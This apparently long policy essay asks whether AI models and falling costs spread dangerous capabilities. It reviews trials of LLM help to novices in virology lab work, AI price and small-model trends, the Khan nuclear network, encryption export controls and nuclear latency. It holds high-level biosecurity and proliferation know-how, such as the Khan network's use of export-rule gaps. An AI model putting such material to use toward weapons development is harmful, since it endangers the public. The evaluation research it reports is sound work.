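### Can AI be the teacher?

A good teacher looks at a failed experiment and suggests what to change, which no document can do. AI models can now do some of this for anyone who asks. The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025 to measure how much this helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial.

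The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Of the two groups, 76 people could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. They worked without a teacher for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main question was how many would complete the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

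Only nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through almost every procedure and mastered growing cells about six days sooner.

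In a much smaller, earlier pilot at Los Alamos, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1. Three people with AI and one without succeeded at the first attempt, but if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Observers also helped anyone who got stuck.

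Written tests give a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with and without AI. On one set, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments, novices with AI scored higher than expert virologists, who averaged 22.2% without it. In a study reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had non-experts write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus and judged whether the instructions were feasible.

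| Study | Task | With AI | Internet only | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Three central laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 times the success rate (0.24–2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 times the success rate (p = 0.059) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Protein from bacteria, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Too few people to estimate |
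| Zhang and colleagues | Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% | About 5 times the score |
| Zhang and colleagues | All eight sets of problems | Over 17% | About 5% | 4.16 times the odds (2.63–6.87) |
| AISI | Writing feasible instructions | Not given | Not given | 4.7 times the odds (2.8–7.9) |

Odds ratios look larger than the changes in success rate they represent. If 20% of people could write feasible instructions using the internet alone, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54% could with AI, not 94%. Also, only ten people took Zhang and colleagues' written tests, alternating between using AI and not using it. Even so, people did clearly better with AI on the written tests, but not clearly better in the laboratory.

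### Why the two kinds of result differ

Doing well on a test is easier than completing an experiment, partly because one mistake can ruin the whole experiment. Somebody with an 80% chance of getting each of ten consecutive steps right will finish only 11% of the time, while getting eight out of ten questions right on a test still earns a score of 80%.

Another limitation of test questions is that an expert has already noticed that something is wrong, decided which facts matter and put them in technical language. A novice at the bench has to do all of this before a model can help. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* described a similar problem with tests built on images chosen for scientific papers, which can miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Some test scores leave out images altogether. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance,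 gives a Virology Capabilities Test result that excludes the 172 of 279 questions that need a picture.

The form of the question also matters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares several of the company's models on two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. All of them beat the average person on the virology test, but none matched the median scientist with a doctorate on the other, which required written answers to questions about faulty procedures.

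Laboratory work also takes manual and visual skill. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. In an early version of the Los Alamos pilot, a model with vision and voice repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses the Active Site trial using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the main reason the novices failed. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group asked for materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of the 56 went on to succeed, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the lab work. But many had asked for several pieces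 of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

So about half of those who started made the wrong choice at a step that requires no manual skill, often after bad advice from a model. The 41% may give too favorable a picture of the rest, since people who chose well were probably more careful at the bench too. But the finding changes what the trial implies for the future, because better models can correct wrong advice far more easily than they can teach manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

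More than half of the trial's internet-only group, who had no AI, managed to grow cells within eight weeks. This surprised Hong and colleagues, who had expected beginners to find it difficult because students traditionally learn it from a mentor. The result fits the argument of Jia and colleagues, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. They estimate that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years, but they think the simplest kinds of misuse do not require that skill. The trial gives less support to their claim about simple misuse, since about 93% of the internet-only group never completed the central tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory that somebody else had set up.

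AI models are still weak at expert judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratories up to the point of a decision and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. A one-sentence hint often showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it. People say the same of students who have read a great deal but have little practical experience.

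All the laboratory figures are for old models. ChatGPT o1 dates from late 2024, and the Active Site participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, with GPT-5 arriving around the sixth week. One of the trial's authors, writing for the research group METR (2026), notes that developers released four new leading models during the trial. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so such evidence will always lag behind the models that people are using. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* also quotes AISI as saying that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. That claim is hard to weigh without figures for a comparison group, because some novices in the Active Site trial succeeded without AI.

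Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a larger effect. Before the results came out, they predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% without it would complete the central tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

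None of these trials tests a powerful actor. A government can hire people who already know how to run a laboratory, but it may lack the rarer judgement that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in short supply in Iraq. To measure whether AI provides that judgement, researchers would have to recruit teams of experts and set them unsolved problems, which the METR author expects to be much harder than teaching beginners to grow cells.

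### Buying skill instead of learning it

People can also make up for a missing skill by buying a product or service that replaces it, as happened in both laboratory trials. Active Site gave its novices ready-made DNA and sent their samples to a company that read the sequences within a day. At Los Alamos, the researchers purified the DNA with a commercial kit before the volunteers began. Biologists once had to learn to do all these jobs themselves, so the trials measured only the skills that suppliers had not replaced.

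A kit works because its manufacturer has already solved the awkward problems and built the solutions into the product. Companies were soon selling finished TEA lasers too, and their customers did not need to know about the length of a wire. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised that this could undermine their argument, since a bomb-maker who can buy reliable components has less to reinvent.

Contract laboratories go further and sell the work itself, with their staff using their own skill to produce the result a customer describes. The customer does not learn that skill, however, and depends on the seller when something goes wrong. Libya, for example, bought centrifuge equipment from the Khan network but never got a working enrichment plant out of it.

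Automation may reduce even that dependence. For *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, Riddle (2026) visited the American company Ginkgo Bioworks, where AI-directed robots are replacing laboratory benches. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that already do some biological design work by themselves, and says that machines may later run the experiments too. For now, laboratory work is still the slow part. A Google and MIT survey, which Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

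To make a robot do a task, somebody has to specify every movement, temperature and waiting time, including those that a technician would never think to mention. The finished program is a document, so unlike the technician's skill, it can be copied by anyone with the same robot. As long as only a few companies own the robots, they can check each customer's request and refuse it. They have no such control over a state that buys its own robots.

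## How markets and falling costs spread a capability

A company that builds a scarce skill into a kit or a robot does so to sell it. A government laboratory can benefit from a discovery it keeps secret, but a company must show its product to customers to earn money from it. Buyers can take the product apart, and suppliers know what went into it. Once it sells well, rivals have a reason to pay for research that had looked too risky. If several companies offer the same thing, they compete on price, and people who could not afford it before can buy it.

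Fuchs and Hall gave away atomic bomb secrets out of conviction, a fairly rare motive and much less common than wanting money. If one seller turns away a dangerous customer, the customer can also ask another, just as Evans's team could take its horsepox paper to a third journal.

### What a falling price does

If a capability costs $10 million to use today and becomes ten times cheaper each year, it will cost $1 million after one year, $100,000 after two and $10,000 after three. More generally, if the cost starts at *C* and is divided by *f* every year, a budget of *B* is enough after log(*C*/*B*) / log *f* years.

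Roughly three million adults worldwide own at least $10 million, and well over two billion own at least $10,000. If one person in a million would use the capability to cause devastation, a fall in its price from $10 million to $10,000 raises the number of such people who could afford it from about three to more than two thousand. But few of them would spend everything they own on it, and they may lack other things they need to use it.

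A state that could pay $10 million at the start gains mainly as more others acquire the capability, because it could hire, copy or steal from any of them.

### How fast rivals learn and countries adopt

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process, and they knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year. Developing a major product often took three years or more, so rivals could hear about it before the work was half done. They heard from engineers who changed jobs, from suppliers and customers, and at professional meetings. They also read patents and dismantled products.

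In an earlier study of 48 products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures a later stage, when firms build on each other's work and cite it. The most common delay between firms was 4.8 years for technology and 3.3 years for science. So a firm may keep much of its lead even if its secret gets out within a year.

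Technologies take longer to spread to whole countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely between technologies. In an earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), railways and steam and motor ships took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. A technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster on average. Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption dates from the shape of each technology's growth, and they discarded nearly a third of these estimates as implausible, usually because the data were too noisy or started too late.

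Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) used newer data on 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* and put the average lag at 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000. They work for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. According to its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in 2022 because the internet was already in place. By contrast, genetically modified crops still take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval.

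The ability to use an idea matters more than where it came from. WIPO finds that when a new combination of technologies originates in India, inventors there take an average of 11 years to reuse it, while inventors in the United States take three. A powerful actor may therefore exploit a discovery sooner than the country that made it.

All of this evidence is about civilian technology, so it could overstate or understate how quickly weapons spread. Firms advertise their products, and anyone can buy one and take it apart, which isn't possible with a rival's warhead. Engineers who move between civilian firms rarely go to prison for using what they know, whereas most governments punish people who sell weapons technology to unauthorized buyers. Economists also study technologies that became widespread, so their averages leave out those that didn't. For these reasons, weapons should spread more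 slowly than telephones. But a government that feels threatened will pay far more than any commercial buyer, and will also use spies.

The adoption figures also don't distinguish ignorance from poverty or lack of interest. A country without railways in 1880 usually knew what a railway was. Some states without nuclear weapons could build them but have chosen not to, so the number of states that have them is a poor measure of how far the knowledge has spread.

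### The Khan network

Nuclear technology has had a private market too. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. He helped translate some of the designs, and when he went home in December 1975 he took copies and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan then bought much of what it needed from European suppliers, often legally, because export rules covered complete enrichment equipment better than individual components. It could make weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s, and it tested bombs in 1998.

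By then Khan and his suppliers had turned their purchasing network into a sales network. In 1987 its agents met Iranian officials in Dubai and sold them drawings and sample parts for Pakistan's first type of centrifuge, reportedly for about $3 million. Pakistan was moving to a better model, so the old one was cheap to supply. In 1990 a middleman offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment for $5 million in advance and a 10% commission on equipment. Iraqi officials suspected a trap, and the Gulf War ended any chance of a deal. North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to the memoirs of Pervez Musharraf, who was Pakistan's president when the network collapsed.

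Libya was the most ambitious customer. From 1997 it bought complete centrifuges, then ordered 10,000 of the newer model. It also received drawings of a 1960s Chinese warhead. Estimates of what it paid start at around $100 million. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, and its owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops and dealers in Turkey, South Africa, Switzerland and elsewhere did other jobs, some knowing more than others about the real customer.

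American and British intelligence had an informant in the network. In October 2003 they got a ship carrying Malaysian parts to Libya to divert to an Italian port. Two months later Libya gave up its weapons programmes and handed over its documents, which exposed others involved. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan later said he had not acted alone, and how much Pakistan's governments and army knew is still disputed.

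The pursuit of profit clearly spread technology that Urenco and Pakistan had each tried to keep secret. The network offered its goods to at least four states in sixteen years, with little apparent concern for what any of them would do. But what its customers got fell far short of a bomb. Libya had only tested small groups of centrifuges by the time it gave up its program. Iran first enriched uranium to reactor grade at its Natanz plant in 2006, nineteen years after the Dubai meeting. North Korea got furthest. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall that its engineers said held 2,000 centrifuges, but by then it had already tested bombs made from plutonium. Nobody outside the country knows how much Khan contributed to those centrifuges.

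Selling also made the trade harder to hide. Every new customer and subcontractor could inform on the rest, and the machines had to travel through ports. The drawings were harder to track than the machines. Swiss investigators found digital copies of centrifuge and warhead designs on computers belonging to members of the network. The Swiss government had the files destroyed but could not know whether other copies existed.

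### Encryption that would not stay at home

In the early 1990s, the United States tried to control the export of strong encryption software, which consisted entirely of such files. Its export rules classed the software as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks. Cryptographers had been publishing the principles since the 1970s, but the government wanted to keep foreigners from getting good, easy-to-use products so that the NSA could continue to read their messages.

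In practice, companies could easily get permission to export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys, too many for an ordinary eavesdropper to try but not for the NSA. The web browser company Netscape therefore made two versions of its software, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

Code was easy to copy. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and within days it was on computers abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because export rules did not restrict printed matter. More than 70 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version and turned them back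 into a working program. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption code, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that source code was protected speech.

The weak products also became easier to break as computers got cheaper. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours, though such keys had once been thought safe from anyone but a large government.

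By the late 1990s companies needed strong encryption to sell goods over the internet, and foreign customers had little reason to buy an American product if the American government could read the data it encrypted. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. American software firms complained that American export limits lost them sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review.

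The export controls failed at their stated purpose, because a foreign government or a careful criminal could get PGP from 1991 onward. But most people abroad used whatever encryption came with their browser, and for several years that was weak. The NSA probably benefited a good deal from the delay, but the controls also left the public with a lasting flaw. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using old export-grade keys, which by then took about $100 of rented computing time to break.

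### The falling price of AI

AI models combine features of both cases. Training a leading model takes an enormous data center, but the finished model is a file that can be copied. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

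The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. The main estimate in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games since 2023, none of which measures whether a model can help someone do harm.

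*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a different method and found a much slower fall, of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Its price index uses 21,024 list prices, adjusted for each model's estimated ability. The prices of individual models hardly moved, so nearly all of the fall came from better models arriving at similar prices. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but the data cover too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's estimate.

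Applied to the capability that costs $10 million, the estimates lead to very different waits:

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after three years | Wait until $10,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | $4,600 | 2.7 years |
| Tenfold (the earlier example) | $10,000 | 3 years |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, two years after a level is first reached) | $96,000 | 4.5 years |
| 40% (Zhu) | $2.2 million | 13.5 years |

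Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu averages across all models on sale. An economist adjusting national statistics for inflation needs something like Zhu's index. For the spread of a dangerous capability, the price of the cheapest capable model is the better measure, because an attacker needs only one model that works. But the 13-fold figure is based on test questions, so it may overstate how quickly attacks become cheaper.

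A company that sells its model's answers can refuse a customer, however low the price. But refusing no longer keeps the capability from that customer when a comparable model is small enough to run on the customer's own machine.

### Capabilities in small models

Using scores for more than 5,000 open models, Puri (2026) found in the RAND paper *Small models, big threats* that the size a model needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. That was a middling score, as the best was 52%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* (2025) reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures.

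Puri also estimated the computing power needed to repeat known campaigns of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images with models of this kind. Nearly all would run on consumer hardware, and ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for the most demanding. Legitimate work such as predicting protein structures needs more computing power, so a limit low enough to prevent these campaigns would also block that research. The estimates assume that small models are good enough for these jobs, which Puri acknowledges nobody has fully shown.

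These harms are also easier to cause because they require only text and sound. Someone with a small model that gave perfect advice about centrifuges would still have to build a working enrichment plant, which Libya never managed to do.

### Whether the gap closes

Falling costs let poorer actors do what the leaders could do a year or two earlier. But the leaders are advancing too, and their spending is growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If more money keeps buying better models, poorer actors might never catch up.

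Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the answer depends on how one measures performance. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with a "meek" developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Starting from the same effective computing power *C*₀, the meek developer has *a*ᵗ*C*₀ after *t* years and the frontier developer has *b*ᵗ*C*₀, where *b* > *a* > 1. If *P* is the performance that a given amount of computing power buys, the gap is

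*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀).

If *P* has a ceiling, such as 100% on a test, both developers approach it and the gap shrinks to nothing. If *P* grows with the logarithm of computing power, the gap is *t* log(*b*/*a*), which widens without limit. The dividing line is growth with the logarithm of the logarithm, where the gap settles at a constant. If *P* grows steadily but more slowly than this, the gap shrinks to nothing even if *P* has no ceiling.

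Whether an ability has a ceiling can depend on how it is measured. A model's success rate on one-hour tasks can't exceed 100%, so a developer with less computing power eventually catches up. The length of the longest task a model can manage has no such limit, so leading developers can keep extending their lead. Chess programs on large computers continue to improve, but a cheap phone has long been able to beat the world champion.

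Many dangers depend on whether a model reaches a fixed level of ability, as beating the world chess champion does, rather than on whether it is the best model available. If a model can reliably help a novice through the hard part of making a weapon, a better model elsewhere does not make it less dangerous. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that capabilities with a fixed threshold will eventually reach many developers. The frontier's lead matters more in a contest, such as one between an attacker looking for flaws and a defender repairing them, provided the defender has the better model.

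In this model, the meek developer eventually reaches any given level of computing power, but it takes log *b* / log *a* times as long as the frontier developer. Suppose that shared progress multiplies both developers' effective computing power by four each year, and that growth in spending multiplies the frontier developer's by another four, which is about the rate at which Anthropic's spending has grown. Then *a* is 4, *b* is 16, and the meek developer takes twice as long. The frontier developer's lead therefore grows as thresholds get harder, from one year for a threshold it reaches in one year to five years for a threshold it reaches in five.

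The measured lags have not widened in this way so far, perhaps because real followers don't have fixed budgets and can copy the leaders' methods. If leaders kept more of their methods secret, shared progress would slow and followers would wait longer.

The model also gives a reason to expect export controls on chips to delay a rival without stopping it, at least where what matters is reaching a threshold. The controls have created a market for smuggled chips. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months. It used false shipping papers, much as Khan's suppliers did. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards such channels. This argument is more convincing for a university in Brazil, which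 would accept a supervised service, than for an army that doesn't want to be supervised.

A rival state, unlike a meek developer, can increase its own spending. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. If a developer started with 7% of the frontier's computing power, and its effective computing power grew 16-fold a year, as the frontier's did, it would stay just under a year behind.

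## Why knowing how to build a weapon does not always lead to building it

Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. It also enriches uranium and builds rockets that put satellites in orbit. Its engineers could almost certainly make a nuclear weapon, but no Japanese government since 1945 has asked them to. Japan therefore has a latent capability, meaning that it could build a weapon within a known time but has not done so.

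The last step of the argument against relying on ignorance is that if many hold a capability, at least one will use it. Countries like Japan are relevant to this step because a state that knows how to make a weapon still has to decide to build it, and then to use it.

Estimates of how many states could build a nuclear weapon depend on whether they count states that know how or states that can make the material. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how. Fewer can make the uranium or plutonium. The blog post *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, who counted at least twenty countries that had built or acquired centrifuge technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, notes that for five decades most states able to produce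 the material have put off building a weapon or decided against it.

Nuclear weapons have also spread more slowly over time. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) counts ten states that have acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. Seven did so between 1945 and 1974, or about one every four years. Only three have followed in the half century since, most recently North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006.

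### Kemp's case that the technical barrier has gone

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that bombs became easier to make, so increasing difficulty would not explain this slowdown. The wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a small centrifuge plant could cost as little as $20 million. Such a plant could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator.

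Kemp studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very few people and little technology, arguably no more than most developing countries could now provide. The basic design dates from the 1960s and has not needed to change, while ordinary industry has improved everywhere. Kemp concludes that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

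American officials had foreseen that gas centrifuge technology could spread. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a report by Union Carbide, a government contractor, that found even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly. In 1960 the United States tried to make centrifuge research secret again. But foreigners working abroad had made the key advances, so the new rules mainly restricted Americans.

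### Other reasons the bomb spread slowly

Gheorghe attributes the slowdown to control over suppliers. In the early Cold War, several countries competed to sell nuclear technology, and buyers could use that competition to get better terms and weaker safeguards. From 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a cartel, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales of enrichment plants and of plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

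The timing fits, but with only ten cases, other explanations fit too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970, and by 1974 several of the most determined states already had the bomb. Gheorghe also expected nuclear weapons to spread faster as American dominance faded, which she dates to about 2014. No new state has acquired them in the twelve years since, although she did not say how soon one would.

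If Kemp is right, a supplier cartel cannot stop a state that makes its own centrifuges. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* replies that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, the countries of most concern, could not make centrifuges themselves and bought what they needed abroad. But a state that could make its own may still buy equipment because buying looks quicker. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete a centrifuge based on the design Khan had stolen, while countries that developed a simpler type themselves took two years on average.

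Montgomery uses that estimate in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* to argue that the spread of centrifuges slowed the spread of the bomb, because the buyers struggled with a difficult design and their purchases exposed them to foreign intelligence. This conclusion holds only if the buyers could have succeeded by themselves. But Montgomery also writes that Pakistan, Iran and Libya lacked the industry and trained people to make good use of what they had. If so, they might have had no centrifuges at all without Khan.

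Kemp accepts that poor organisation can still stop a state from building a weapon. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their institutions. Libya paid the Khan network at least five times Kemp's estimate of the cost of a small plant, but never got one working. Montgomery cites research suggesting that dictators who rule through personal loyalty try to get nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. It would be unwise to rely on such failures.

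Some governments had both the skill and the desire to build nuclear weapons, but their allies persuaded them not to. In the 1970s South Korea had a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. The United States threatened to reconsider the alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. The threat worked because South Korea depended on American troops and had no other way to get such a plant soon.

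Military force has a more doubtful record. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraq responded by starting a larger, secret enrichment programme, which was still running when the Gulf War began ten years later.

Many states did not want the bomb enough to build it. Montgomery writes that Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany only explored the option, while Brazil and Argentina went somewhat further. Sweden had advanced plans by the early 1960s but dropped them as the cost became clearer and public opposition grew.

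A lack of motive may not last. In several recent polls, about 70% of South Koreans said their country should have its own nuclear weapons. A state with a latent capability could act on such a change of mind much faster than one that had to start from the beginning.

### Money and organisation

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, explains more generally why armed forces may not adopt an innovation they know about. According to his adoption-capacity theory, adoption depends on how much the innovation costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it well.

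The aircraft carrier shows why organisation matters, because navies that all had the basic idea differed in how well they used it. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields, which changed naval warfare. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to do the same and failed. By 2018, China's navy had been working on carriers for two decades and was only beginning to become competent.

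Nuclear weapons need far less reorganisation. Horowitz considers them expensive but easy for an organisation to adopt, according to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of his 2010 book on the theory. Even a few crude bombs make a state much more powerful, and the state can spread the spending over many years. The theory therefore predicts that more states will build them as the cost falls.

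Since 1974 the cost of building nuclear weapons has fallen, but fewer states have built them. Horowitz attributes this partly to many capable states choosing to rely on an alliance with the United States instead. A state's money and organisation are therefore a better guide to whether it could adopt a weapon than to whether it will.

The theory also predicts that technologies with civilian buyers will spread faster than purely military ones, as railways did in the nineteenth century. Horowitz expected the same of AI. If armies could use much the same algorithms as companies, any lead would be short, but AI developed only for military purposes might give whoever had it first a longer lead.

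### Stolen designs and advanced weapons

Even a state with money, determination and the blueprints may be unable to copy an advanced weapon. According to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023), Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs for American stealth fighters. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) that such thefts help less than people assume, because weapons have become so complex.

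In an interview with Gady (2019), the Gillis explain that stolen designs may be out of date and leave out how to make the materials or fit the parts together. A modern weapon can have hundreds of thousands of components, and a slight impurity in a turbine blade can destroy an aircraft. Much of the know-how is tacit and spread across thousands of people, so hiring one engineer does not provide it. China had been working on jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

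China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22. China has since replaced the J-20's Russian engines with its own and built hundreds of the aircraft, though outsiders cannot be sure that it performs as well as the F-22. By comparison, the Soviet Union copied the American atomic bomb in four years. The fighter's complexity thus seems to have given the United States a long but temporary lead.

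The Gillis think copying has become harder, while Kemp thinks it has become easier. Both can be right, because a new fighter has to compete with an enemy's best aircraft, whereas a crude atomic bomb, like many dangerous uses of AI, only has to meet a fixed standard.

An actor may also get much of what it wants from a cheaper weapon than the one it cannot copy. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate about drone warfare had almost faded away, partly because reliable drones were harder to develop than most people thought. By 2024 Russia and Ukraine were each building more than a million small drones a year. Most had a much shorter range than the large American drones in the earlier debate and were easy to shoot down or jam, but they were cheap enough to lose in large numbers.

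### When states agree not to

States sometimes promise not to use weapons they could easily build. Sandberg suggests that bans tend to hold when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. Bans tend to fail under the opposite conditions, for example when people have strong reasons to want a technology and can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor.

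The ban on blinding lasers meets only some of these conditions. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyesight, and the United States was developing similar weapons. That October, states agreed on a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, and it came into force in 1998. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, this was the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle.

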